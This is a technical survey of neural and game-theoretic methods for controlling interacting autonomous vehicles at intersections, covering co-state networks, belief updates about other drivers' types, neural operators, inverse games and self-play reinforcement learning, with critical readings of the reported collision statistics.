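In the worked example, suppose the network gets the first-second ramp right but predicts λv = 0 afterwards instead of 1.25. The simulated car then ends at 15.5 m/s, where the end condition requires λv = 5, so the check finds a mismatch of 5 over the last two seconds. The check detects the error without using the correct co-state, but overstates it fourfold. The group does not specify whether the backward run starts from the end condition or from the network's own final co-state. Starting from the network's final co-state would miss this mistake.

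The score is also very sensitive to predicted crashes. A car that crosses the edge of an occupied zone at 18 m/s gets a jump of 10,000/18, or about 556, in the backward run, compared with about 10 for a typical yielding manoeuvre. Starts from which the current network would crash should therefore rise to the top of the list, as a designer would want.

However, this check can miss errors, because Pontryagin's conditions hold at every local solution, including one with the cars in the wrong order. If the training data has car 2 go first from some start and the network predicts a consistent trajectory with car 1 first, the score is zero and the active learner does not select that start.

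The Pontryagin neural operator (Zhang et al., 2024) uses the same mismatch as a training loss and needs no BVP solutions. *Co-state Neural Network for Real-time Nonlinear Optimal Control with Input Constraints* (Lian and Inyang-Udoh, 2025) uses a more local version for a single controlled system. Its loss moves each predicted co-state one time step forward through the equations and compares the result with the next predicted co-state.

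### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on the intersection. One predicts the value, and the other two predict the co-state, one trained on randomly spread starts and the other with active learning. They drew the starts from the usual range, and both players used the wide collision zone, which the group's other papers call non-aggressive. For each start, they again kept the solution with the best total.

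For the random starts they used *Latin hypercube* sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal slices and samples every slice. The training pool held 1,573 starts, the pool for active learning 1,000 and the test set 575. In each round of active learning, the program scored 50 randomly chosen candidates and solved the 10 with the highest scores. They repeated every training run twenty times for several training sizes, with new random samples and initial weights each time.

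In the tests, the trained network drove both cars in closed loop from starting states where the true equilibrium has no collision. It chose a new acceleration every 0.03 s, or about 33 times a second, so a car at 18 m/s travelled 54 cm between decisions. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their trained networks could make 500 decisions a second.

The co-state networks led to fewer collisions than the value networks, and the improvement was statistically significant in t-tests. The text does not give the collision percentages, so it is hard to tell how much safer the co-state networks were.

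The mean squared error of the predicted co-states did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, but the spread of the error was larger for the value networks. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that collisions become more frequent as this spread grows, and leave testing this to future work. The link is plausible because some methods in their 2023 comparison also had average errors that looked tolerable, yet crashed because of a few very wrong accelerations.

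Active learning helped less, lowering the collision rate significantly only with 250 training samples. At 300, the advantage was gone. The group suggests that Latin hypercube sampling is already efficient when the test starts come from the same range as the training starts. Their conclusion that active learning improves safety further "when data size increases" goes beyond this result. The significant result at 250 samples could also be luck. If they had tested five sizes with no real effect at any, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 23%.

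Even if the effect is real, it saves little computing time here. Fifty fewer BVP solutions would save about four minutes at 5 s each, or 25 minutes for the two-drone game at 30 s each. The training sizes also leave out 400 solved starts that the group used to decide when to stop training, so a network with 250 training samples needed 650 solutions.

### What the value network was missing

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the method beats the "state-of-the-art" on the same data budget. That claim depends on the baseline, which lacked the part that the group itself had found to matter most.

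The value network's training data contained only starts, times and values, and the error in its predicted values decided when training stopped. Every BVP solution also contains the co-state, so obtaining it takes no extra computing time. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues were already training value networks on both values and co-states, with a separate loss term for the gradient. In the 2023 paper, removing this term made the controllers less safe.

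The 2025 experiment therefore changes two things at once. The co-state network has a different output from the value network, and it is also trained on gradient data, which the value network is not. Either change could explain the fewer collisions. Separating their effects would require a value network trained on values and gradients from the same 250 solutions, and the paper does not include such a network.

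Work on optimal control, which has only one decision maker, suggests that this comparison could change the conclusions. Azmi, Kalise and Kunisch (2020), in *Optimal Feedback Law Recovery by Gradient-Augmented Sparse Polynomial Regression*, fitted polynomials to value functions using data from Pontryagin's principle, and found that adding gradients reduced the number of training samples needed. *Adaptive Deep Learning for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2019) had already combined gradient data with adaptive choice of training points, as the 2025 paper does, but in a value network. *Hessian-augmented Supervised Learning for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2026) adds second derivatives, computed along each solved trajectory from a matrix Riccati equation. These describe how the co-state changes around the trajectory, so each solution also gives the network information about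 nearby states.

The group's earlier results cannot settle the matter. In 2022, supervised value networks with the gradient term led to collisions from 4.33% of the safe starts when both players were non-aggressive, the case closest to the 2025 set-up. But those networks had hidden layers of 64 units and trained on 1,700 trajectories, while the 2025 networks had layers of 16 units and the group discusses comparisons at 250 and 300 samples.

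The group favoured the baseline in the network architecture. A single value network failed to generalise, so they replaced it with two sub-networks and a switch that blends them according to whether a car has passed the crossing. The co-state network was a plain single network.

The experiment also doesn't test the argument about structure. A controller only uses the current λv, which is one number, so a network could predict that number or the acceleration directly, without entry times, exit times or jump sizes. The comparison includes no such network, so it doesn't show whether the four-number description helped or whether any network trained on co-states would have done as well.

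The practical lesson, which is narrower than the paper's claim, is that a designer should train on co-states in some form when a BVP solver has already computed them. It is an open question whether the network should output the co-state or a value whose gradient matches it. An advantage of the value is that one can also check it against the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations.

### Cars that steer

The step structure depends on linear motion, and a car that can turn does not move linearly. On the narrow road, each car has a position (x, y), a heading ψ and a speed v, and its co-state follows

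λx′ = ∂φ/∂x,  λy′ = ∂φ/∂y,
λψ′ = v(λx sin ψ − λy cos ψ),  λv′ = −(λx cos ψ + λy sin ψ).

The two position components of the co-state are still constant away from the collision zone. The heading and speed components now depend on the car's path, so computing the controls would require simulating the car and the co-state together, instead of simple arithmetic on a few numbers.

The error from treating the cars' dynamics as linear depends on the manoeuvre. On the narrow road, Zhang and colleagues sampled headings from −0.15 to 0.18 radians, roughly the full range the cars can reach, where the cosine stays within 2% of 1. Fixing the speed v at 20 m/s in the heading equation causes a larger error, because the term containing v is then 20% too small when the car is doing 25 m/s. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that intersections, roundabouts and lane changes can be treated as approximately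 linear, sometimes in coordinates that follow the road, and this seems reasonable for gentle manoeuvres.

The shape of the collision zone is a second difficulty. Two cars on the narrow road collide when they come within 1.5 m of each other, so the zone is a disc around the other car and has no separate edges for entering and leaving. The co-state jumps along the line between the two cars, so the jump has both a direction and a size. The five kinds of interaction reduce to passing on one side or the other and unavoidable crashes.

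The two-drone game looks like a better candidate. The group describes its motion as nonlinear because a drone's sideways acceleration is g times the tangent of its tilt angle, but the loss penalizes the square of the same tangent. If the tangent replaces the angle as the control, the motion is linear and the effort loss is quadratic, as in the intersection game. The co-state of this twelve-variable game therefore has the step structure, with a three-component jump. The group has reported only value networks for this game, and testing a co-state network on it would show whether the advantage of the co-state grows with the size of the game.

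For motion that no such substitution makes linear, Zhang and colleagues point to *Koopman operator theory* but do not try it. The approach is to find new coordinates, usually more than the original system has, in which a nonlinear system evolves linearly. Any extra coordinates would enlarge the co-state, so the network would have to predict more values.

Co-state networks can control a nonlinear system without the step structure. Lian and Inyang-Udoh trained a network on BVP solutions to predict the next 11 co-states from the current state. It matched a standard solver and coped with disturbances, but they tested it only on a system with one state variable. *Neural Co-state Regulator* (2025) describes the same design for systems with several state variables. Agboola, Tong and Inyang-Udoh (2026), in *An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints*, applied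 it to a robot with the same equations of motion as the cars on the narrow road, and trained the network without BVP solutions. Their program simulates 30 steps using the accelerations and turning rates that the predicted co-states imply, adds up the loss, and adjusts the network to lower it.

The robot reached its target in all 100 trials without obstacles, which began from random starts within the training range. With obstacles, Agboola and colleagues report performance comparable to a nonlinear model predictive controller with less than a hundredth of the computation. But they trained the network without obstacles, and a separate optimisation at run time changes the control whenever the robot gets too close to one. The learned co-state is therefore smooth, and the network doesn't have to learn the jump that makes the intersection game hard. The obstacles were also fixed circles rather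 than players with their own goals.

The co-state does not always determine the control. At the intersection, effort has a quadratic loss, so each co-state corresponds to exactly one best acceleration. Without a loss on effort, the best control would depend only on the sign of a combination of co-states, and the co-state would not determine the control on stretches where that combination stayed at zero, called *singular arcs*. In *Parametric Value Approximation*, Zhang and colleagues list singular arcs and multiple equilibria as reasons BVP solvers can fail to converge. These failures would leave gaps in a co-state network's training data.

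### More than two cars

The count of five interactions assumes two players. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a similar list exists for more players if nobody can drive backwards. For three cars, they describe a three-dimensional collision zone, with one dimension for each car's position. This zone also has a finite number of faces where a route can enter or leave.

The condition on reversing matters because a car that could back up might cross the same edge any number of times, adding a jump each time. In the two-car game, the condition holds automatically because a car that starts at 18 m/s and brakes as hard as it can for the full 3 s is still moving at 3 m/s.

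With one collision penalty for each pair of cars, a player's co-state can be described by its final speed part and up to three numbers for every other car. That is at most 4 numbers for two cars, 7 for three and 10 for four. The number of orders in which the cars can pass grows much faster, from 2 to 6 to 24. At each boundary between two orders, the jumps change sign and a smooth network blends two incompatible plans. The BVP solver also needs a first guess for each order it should consider. If each car's guess is either accelerating or braking, four cars give only 16 guesses for 24 orders.

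The group has not tested the method with three cars. Its two-car networks also learn from equilibria in which each player's collision zone is fixed and known to the other, while a driver at a real crossing can only guess how much room the other driver wants.

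## Other drivers whose preferences are unknown

A car's equilibrium acceleration depends on both players' losses, but at a real crossing the car has access only to its own. In the intersection game, the missing information is one number, the other player's *player type* θ, which sets the size of that player's collision zone. Each step up in type moves the start of the zone 0.75 m towards the player's own car. The "aggressive" players of earlier sections are type 1 and the "non-aggressive" ones are type 5.

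With five types per player, there are 25 pairs of types, and each pair is a separate game with its own values and equilibrium. A car that plays the equilibrium of the wrong pair may accelerate into a gap that the other driver does not intend to leave. The controller therefore has to estimate the other driver's type while both cars are moving, and it needs a policy for the pair it estimates.

### Inferring a type from an acceleration

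In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this with types 1 and 5 only. Each car holds a *belief*, the probability that the other car is aggressive, and updates it every 0.05 s from the acceleration it observes. The update assumes that a driver chooses an acceleration with probability proportional to e^H, where H is the Hamiltonian for that acceleration. The program considers the 16 whole-number accelerations from −5 to 10 m/s².

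At the intersection, the driver's own acceleration u appears in H only in the terms λv·u − u², which equal a constant minus (u − ½λv)². Since ½λv is the equilibrium acceleration, the probabilities form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of about 0.7 m/s². An acceleration 1 m/s² away from the equilibrium is 0.37 times as likely as the equilibrium, and one 2 m/s² away is 0.02 times as likely.

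Each type has its own equilibrium acceleration, so a car's acceleration is evidence about its type. The table gives illustrative accelerations for car 2, in m/s², at some moment before the crossing.

| | Car 1 is aggressive | Car 1 is non-aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car 2 is aggressive** | 0 | +1 |
| **Car 2 is non-aggressive** | −1 | 0 |

Suppose car 1 is aggressive and starts with a belief of 80% that car 2 is aggressive too. Car 2 then brakes at 1 m/s². This is exactly what a non-aggressive car would do (relative likelihood 1) and 1 m/s² away from what an aggressive car would do (0.37). Bayes' rule multiplies each type's earlier probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

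0.8 × 0.37 / (0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.60.

Before the next update, the program mixes 95% of this belief with 5% of the initial one, so that no probability gets stuck at zero. If car 2 brakes at 1 m/s² again, the belief falls to 36%, so a tenth of a second of gentle braking is enough to reverse the estimate.

The estimate moves this fast because the bell curve is narrow, and its width is arbitrary. Measuring every loss in units ten times as large doesn't change the players' preferences or the equilibrium, but it increases the standard deviation to 2.2 m/s². The same braking would then lower the belief only from 80% to 78%. A designer would have to base the width on how much real drivers' accelerations vary.

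The car treats the more probable type as certain and uses the value network trained for that pair of types, so beliefs of 51% and 99% lead to the same acceleration.

### Knowing that the other car is also guessing

Car 2's best acceleration also depends on which type it believes car 1 is, so the table has two columns. Zhang and colleagues compare two kinds of player. A *non-empathetic* player assumes that the other car knows the player's type. An *empathetic* player knows that the other car is uncertain about the player's type, and keeps track of what the other car believes.

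Suppose car 1 is aggressive and car 2 is non-aggressive, but car 2 thinks there is an 80% chance that car 1 is non-aggressive. Car 2 therefore holds its speed. If car 1 is non-empathetic, it uses only the left column, where an aggressive car 2 would hold its speed. Its belief that car 2 is aggressive then rises from 50% to 73%, even though car 2 is non-aggressive.

An empathetic car 1 averages over the two columns, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The likelihood of holding speed is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.49 if car 2 is aggressive and 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.87 if it is not. The belief that car 2 is aggressive falls to 36%, which is the right direction.

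### Collisions after a wrong first guess

In the simulations, both cars had the same type, updating method and initial belief, which assigned 80% probability to one of the two types. The group tested value networks trained with hybrid and supervised learning, the two best methods in its earlier comparison.

| Initial belief about the other | True type of both | Players | Hybrid | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
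| Aggressive | Aggressive | Either kind | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Non-aggressive | Non-aggressive | Either kind | 0.67% | 6.67% |
| Aggressive | Non-aggressive | Empathetic | 2.00% | 2.67% |
| Aggressive | Non-aggressive | Non-empathetic | 2.67% | 2.67% |
| Non-aggressive | Aggressive | Empathetic | 2.00% | 8.00% |
| Non-aggressive | Aggressive | Non-empathetic | 2.67% | 4.00% |

A wrong first guess about the other driver's preferences raises the hybrid networks' collision rate to between 2% and 3%. The cars reach the crossing after about 0.6 to 1.1 s, which leaves time for 11 to 21 updates, but a car that starts with the wrong plan also has to correct it in that time.

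The group concludes that the hybrid networks were safer in all settings, but the two kinds of network tied in three of the eight. The differences may also rest on few collisions, because every rate is a multiple of 1/150. If each setting had 150 runs, 2.00% against 8.00% is 3 collisions against 12. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 1 time in 30 if the methods were equally safe.

Empathy made no clear difference. With empathy, the hybrid networks had about one fewer collision in each of the two wrong-belief cases, but the supervised networks had twice as many when both cars were aggressive and each believed the other was not. The simulations also make the inference easier than it would be with real drivers, because the simulated drivers follow the same networks that the observer uses to interpret them. None of these drivers is distracted or plays a different equilibrium.

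### One network for all the games

With two types per player, a designer has to train networks for four games. Hybrid learning took 193 minutes per game, so training for 25 pairs of types would take about 80 hours. A type of 2.5 would need another network.

A *neural operator* is a network that learns a whole family of functions. The group uses a design called DeepONet (Lu and colleagues, 2021), which splits the value into two parts:

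V(x, t, θ) = b₁(θ)·t₁(x, t) + b₂(θ)·t₂(x, t) + … + b_q(θ)·t_q(x, t).

The *trunk* network takes the state and time and outputs the q numbers t₁ to t_q. The *branch* network outputs the q weights. It receives the types θ as a grid of states rather than as numbers, with each state marked 1 if it counts as a collision for this pair of types and 0 if not. The grid points have to be less than 0.75 m apart along the road, or two neighbouring types could produce the same input.

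This split suits the belief update because only the trunk takes the state as input. One pass through the trunk gives the slopes of all q functions, and the co-state for any pair of types is then a sum of these slopes, weighted by stored values. Comparing 25 games therefore takes little more computation than evaluating one.

### Training an operator without solved games

The operator still has to learn where the value jumps. One option is a *hybrid neural operator*, which trains the branch and trunk on solved games and the HJI equations. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose the *Pontryagin neural operator*, which needs no solved games. It adds a separate co-state network and turns the forward-backward check from active learning into a training loss:

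1. The co-state network drives both cars forward from a sampled start to the end of the game.
2. The program runs Pontryagin's equations backward from that end point. This gives a second set of co-states, and adding up the losses along the way gives the value at every moment.
3. Training reduces the gap between the forward and backward co-states, between the operator's slopes and the backward co-states, and between the operator's value and the summed losses.
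3. Further terms penalise the error in the HJI equations at random points and the errors at the end of the game.

The backward run starts from the co-state network's own final output, so one term in step 3 penalises any difference between that output and the co-state that the end loss requires.

Random points rarely land on the edge of the collision zone, but a simulated car must cross that edge to enter the zone, so the backward run captures the jump in the co-state. The program also keeps the starting points where the error in the HJI equations is above average and replaces the rest with new random ones, so the starting points gradually concentrate around collisions and near misses. With the hybrid operator, a person has to know these regions in advance.

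Both operators were trained on the four pairings of types 1 and 5, then controlled both cars in all 25 games. The table gives the hybrid operator's collision rate, then the Pontryagin operator's, excluding starts from which a collision was inevitable. A collision here means entering the zone that the types define, which for the higher types can be a near miss. The table omits games that only swap the two players, because their rates are the same.

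| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Type 1** | 0.17 / 0.17% | 17.0 / 4.33% | 6.33 / 5.67% | 1.00 / 0.00% | 0.50 / 1.00% |
| **Type 2** | | 18.8 / 2.83% | 11.3 / 3.83% | 7.17 / 1.17% | 4.50 / 0.00% |
| **Type 3** | | | 5.33 / 0.67% | 0.33 / 0.50% | 0.83 / 0.67% |
| **Type 4** | | | | 0.00 / 0.00% | 0.33 / 0.33% |
| **Type 5** | | | | | 0.00 / 0.00% |

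Over the 21 pairs that neither operator had seen, the collision rate averaged 5.8% for the hybrid operator and 1.7% for the Pontryagin operator. The Pontryagin operator achieved its lower average without the advantage of training on the range of starts used in the test. The hybrid operator did better on two entries in the table, by one and three collisions in 600.

Both operators did worst when one or both types were low but not both 1. The low rates for high types are partly due to easier starts. For two type 5 cars, the table leaves out the 61% of starts from which the reference solution violates the zone, and in most of the remaining starts the cars can probably avoid each other with little effort. All the unseen pairs lie between the trained ones, so the test doesn't cover drivers more cautious than type 5. The Pontryagin operator doesn't need solved games, so it could draw types at random,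 as it does starts, instead of training on only four pairs.

On the full set of starts with types 4 and 5, the reference solutions violated the zone more often (54.3% of starts) than the hybrid operator (51.6%) or the Pontryagin operator (52.3%). The group attributes this to the solver's heuristic first guesses. Some of the collisions counted as inevitable were therefore avoidable, and the table leaves those starts out.

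As in the earlier comparison, whether the method worked depended on the activation function. With ReLU units, the same Pontryagin operator had collision rates between 81% and 96%.

Training took 27 hours for the Pontryagin operator and 37 hours for the hybrid one, including 5.5 hours spent solving games. The group estimates that a grid solver would need more than 50 hours for all 25 games. At the speed of the recent graphics-card solver by Weekly and Bayen, they would take minutes, if someone extended that solver from one value function to two coupled ones. The case for the operators is stronger in games too large for any grid, but the group has not reported results for the Pontryagin operator on one.

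### Larger games with varying types

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested the hybrid operator on larger games (the narrow road, the lane change and the two drones) with the same four training pairs. They compared it with a supervised operator that had the same architecture. The supervised operator trained on 2,000 solved trajectories, and the hybrid trained on 1,000 plus random states. This kept their total times about equal, at 24 hours for the narrow road, 29 for the lane change and 33 for the drones.

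The hybrid operator had lower collision rates than the supervised operator on both trained and unseen pairs in all three games. The supervised operator had high rates for most pairs and did worst in the drone game. Supervised learning had been nearly perfect when each network learned only one drone game. Covering several types at once seems much harder for a network trained only on solved trajectories.

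The types mean something different in these games. On the narrow road, the distance that counts as a collision is

0.1(θ₁ + θ₂) + 0.05·min(θ₁, θ₂) + 1.25 m,

which runs from 1.5 m for two type 1 cars to 2.5 m for two type 5 cars. Both players use the same distance, so the 25 games differ only in this one number, and three of its values are in the training set. At the intersection, one driver can see a near miss where the other sees nothing wrong. The larger games do not contain that disagreement, and so leave out much of what makes a hidden type dangerous. The group also left a comparison with the Pontryagin operator to future work.

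### When both cars are learning

The belief update above chooses between types the designer listed in advance. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) lets the type be any number in a range, and both cars estimate each other's type during the encounter. (Wenlong Zhang also co-authored the Arizona State papers.) The method, N-PACE, has no value network. At every step, it approximates the game around the current trajectory using linear motion and quadratic losses, solves this simpler game, and repeats until the trajectory stops changing.

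To estimate the other car's type, each car uses its current estimate to predict the other's acceleration, compares the prediction with the actual acceleration, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. The prediction requires an assumption about what the other car believes. Many earlier methods assume the other car is an expert with complete information, which is the same mistake the non-empathetic player makes. In N-PACE, each car keeps two estimates, one of the other car's type and one of the other car's current belief about the first car's type. The first car can update the second estimate because it knows the other car's learning rule and both cars observe the same motion.

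N-PACE can also make a car signal its type to the other car. It adds a term to the car's loss that grows with the gap between its true type and the other car's estimate of that type after the next step. This term favors accelerations that make the type easier to infer.

Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 encounters at an intersection, with random types for both cars.

| Method | Collision rate | Average time to cross |
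| --- | --- | --- |
| Both types known | 0.00% | 1.50 s |
| Treats the other car as an expert | 4.33% | 1.59 s |
| N-PACE | 1.33% | 1.60 s |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 0.1 | 0.33% | 1.52 s |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 1 | 0.00% | 1.50 s |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 10 | 0.00% | 1.49 s |
| Plans for the worst type in the range | 0.66% | 1.65 s |

Tracking the other car's estimate cut collisions from 13 to 4. Signalling removed the rest, though the difference between 4 and 0 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that signalling saves time is stronger, since signalling cars crossed as fast as cars that knew each other's types. They used about 12% more control effort than cars using N-PACE without signalling.

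Soltanian and Zhang also prove that the estimates converge if the learning rate is small enough, whereas the estimates of a car that assumes the other driver is an expert may never converge. The proof requires that the type does not change the curvature of the loss, which holds, for example, when the type is the position of a goal. The theorem does not cover the driving tests, because there the type multiplies a penalty for closeness, which changes the curvature.

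The bigger assumption is that each car knows how the other learns. This is reasonable for two cars with the same software, but Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that a person's way of learning may be unknown. In a lane-merging test, the estimates still converged when the cars were wrong by up to 70% about each other's initial estimates, but began to diverge when the error was larger.

### Estimating losses from motion

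An *inverse game* starts from observed motion and looks for the losses that would make it an equilibrium. Lasse Peters, who led the work on strategy alignment described earlier, developed several such estimators in his Delft dissertation. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, proceeds in a loop:

1. Guess the unknown numbers, for example another car's target lane and preferred speed.
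2. Solve the game for these numbers and compare the predicted motion with the last second of observations.
3. Calculate how the solution would shift if the numbers changed a little, and change them in the direction that improves the match.
4. After at most 30 such steps, solve the game once more and carry out the first control.

He tested the method on a car merging from a ramp into traffic, with 100 runs for each number of cars. With seven cars, it had 1 collision. An estimator that ignored inequality constraints, such as the minimum distance between cars, had 7 collisions, and a game solver that fixed the others' preferences from their first observed lane and speed had 8. A planner that assumed constant speeds had 43.

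Peters's estimator treats the game as still in progress, which affects the preferences it infers. In one example, a player turns left early to avoid someone it will meet later. An estimator that assumes the game ends with the last observation can explain the turn only by an extreme dislike of being near others, so it predicts that the two will move apart quickly. Peters's method attributes the turn to the coming encounter and infers a modest penalty for being near others.

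His estimators look for open-loop equilibria. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) instead requires the estimated losses to produce a feedback equilibrium. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) reduces computation by measuring how far the observed motion is from satisfying the value equations, without solving the game. This error is linear in the unknown numbers, so a formula updates the estimate and its uncertainty at every control step.

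All of these estimators assume that the drivers know each other's losses and only the observer does not. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, drop this assumption and estimate both what each driver wants and what each thinks the other wants. In their main example, two drivers want the same lane, each is wrong about the other's target, and they hold back and block each other. Someone using an ordinary inverse game would conclude that both drivers are content to stay where they are, and would then predict their motion over the next few seconds badly.

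The richer estimate is also harder to determine. Khan and colleagues prove that the search can have several local solutions even in games with linear motion and quadratic losses. In the lane change, their method at first converged to a wrong solution, in which each car believed the other was aiming for the middle of the road. The estimate of one car's belief converged to the true value only when that car began to move over. The estimate of the other car's belief never fully converged, because that belief no longer affected how the cars drove once they had separated.

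### Planning for the other driver's beliefs

The value-network controllers choose the best reply to the current belief and ignore how the belief will change. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason in their 2023 paper, which is that the existence of values and equilibrium policies is still an open question for general-sum differential games in which both sides lack information. Their cars reveal their types because each drives according to its true type, but no car chooses an acceleration based on what it will reveal.

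In Peters's *contingency games*, the planner computes one trajectory for each possible type of the other player. All the trajectories must begin with the same controls until a branching time, which is an estimate of when the type will become clear. For a pedestrian who may walk on or turn back, the car slows a little so that it can respond to either. The value-network controller, by contrast, plans only for the more likely type. Contingency games still take the branching time as an input, so the planner does not consider driving in a way that would make the pedestrian's intention clear sooner. According to Peters, games that model this effect exactly are generally intractable.

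N-PACE with signalling plans for the other car's belief only one step ahead, and it always tries to make that belief accurate, though a driver may prefer it to be wrong. In the illustrative table, a non-aggressive car 2 brakes if it believes car 1 is aggressive and holds its speed otherwise. A non-aggressive car 1 would gain by driving like an aggressive one, and under the Bayesian update a tenth of a second of pretence could be enough to convince car 2. When drivers can gain by bluffing, observers should trust early accelerations less, and bluffers should expect that. None of these methods solves this bluffing game over a whole encounter. Zhang and colleagues mention a method that plans over motion and beliefs together, but it applies only when just one of the two players is uncertain.

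## Learning policies by reinforcement learning and self-play

*Reinforcement learning* starts from a simulator, whereas the methods so far start from the equations of the game. A simulated car tries out controls, and training makes the ones that led to a lower loss more likely. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy drive the other cars, so those cars drive better as the policy improves. This avoids having to solve for an equilibrium or write a model of the other driver, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is an equilibrium.

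### One training loop

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator called GigaFlow. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users on a map. It gives each one a destination and its own random weights for collisions, red lights, lane-keeping and so on.
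2. At every time step, the network receives what each road user could observe, including the positions and speeds of others nearby, and returns probabilities for its controls. The simulator draws a control for each road user and moves them all.
3. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the loss each road user will still collect if everyone keeps the current policy.
4. The training program compares this prediction with what happened. If the critic predicted a loss of 20 and a car braked and ended up with 12, the update makes braking more likely in similar states.
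5. The updated network takes over all the road users.

The update rule, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on eight graphics cards. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

This loop avoids two difficulties of the earlier methods. It never differentiates the collision penalty, so the penalty can change abruptly. The simulated cars also find the edge of the collision zone by driving into it, whereas the random points used to train a physics-informed network mostly miss it.

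GigaFlow also trains against hidden preferences, since no road user knows the others' weights. However, its network has no memory and does not receive other cars' accelerations, which were the evidence in the belief update described earlier. It therefore has to find a response that works well on average over the drivers who might be at a given position and speed.

### Where simultaneous learning ends up

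The go-or-yield game from the first section shows what can go wrong. Here both cars lose exactly 10 if both yield.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car 1 goes** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 10 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

Suppose car 2 goes with probability q. Car 1 loses 10 if it yields and 1,000q on average if it goes, so going is better only if q is below 1%. Besides the two equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields, there is a third in which each goes 1% of the time.

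Two cars that both start by yielding will cycle forever if they always switch to their best replies at the same moment. Each does better by going, so both go. Each then does better by yielding, so both yield again. If they take turns instead, car 1 switches to going, car 2 keeps yielding, and neither can do better by changing.

With small gradient steps, p changes in proportion to 10 − 1,000q and q in proportion to 10 − 1,000p. The gap between p and q therefore grows exponentially. If the cars are trained separately, one ends up always going and the other always yielding, with chance determining which. A single network that controls both cars and receives the same input for each keeps p equal to q, so both settle at 1%. Both cars then yield in 98% of encounters, and each has an average loss of 10. The shared network can do better if the cars' inputs differ, for example by learning that the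 car on the right goes.

Learning can also stall at a policy that is not an equilibrium. Early in training, the cars go about half the time, so going has an average loss of 500. One large update can push p far below 1%. Going would now be the better choice, but the cars almost never try it, so the training program lacks the data to learn this. Both keep yielding, although either could reduce its loss by 10 by going. PPO's limit on each update makes such a jump less likely but does not rule it out.

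Cycles also occur in games with continuous controls. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied general-sum games with linear motion and quadratic losses where all players take gradient steps at once. They proved that learning can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, but that in some games it almost surely moves away from the equilibrium, however close it starts. In their simulations of such games, the policies followed a stable cycle, and the average over the cycle was not an equilibrium either. Such games were easy to generate, which suggests that they are common.

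The zero-sum case is again better behaved. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proved convergence for gradient methods that nest one player's optimisation inside the other's.

Training against a pool of opponents is a common remedy for cycling. In *fictitious play*, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that this average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play are in zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum.

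### Testing for an equilibrium

One can test a finished policy directly, however it was trained:

1. Let the frozen policies play each other and record player 1's average loss.
2. Keep player 2's policy frozen and train a new policy for player 1 against it.
3. Record how much lower player 1's loss becomes.
4. Do the same for player 2.

Each reduction estimates that player's regret. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *exploitability* as the players' average regret, so it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the go-or-yield game, exploitability is 10 if both cars yield and 990 if both go.

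For two simplified poker games, *NashPG* (2025) computes the best response exactly by dynamic programming, and for larger games it trains a new PPO policy against the frozen learned policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) also trains a best-response player, against a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. That player won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones, so self-play had made the program harder to exploit, though still exploitable.

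A trained best response gives only a lower bound on regret, because a better learner might find a larger gain. Adams and colleagues give an upper bound, which may be far above the true regret.

Even an exploitability of zero doesn't make a policy safe with strangers, since two cars that follow different equilibria can still crash.

### Self-play in simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on three outside driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. In Waymax, which is built from recorded Waymo scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios (0.4%). They judged five of these avoidable and the policy's fault. The other cars in Waymax follow recorded paths and adjust their speeds by a simple car-following rule, so they do not negotiate.

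The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, against about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. In that test, the same policy controlled all the traffic, with weights that put safety first, so the figure measures how safely it drives among careful copies of itself.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, ran a test much closer to the intersection game. They trained smaller networks of about 600,000 parameters on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if both held their speed. No cars collided, but with only 63 encounters, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 5%.

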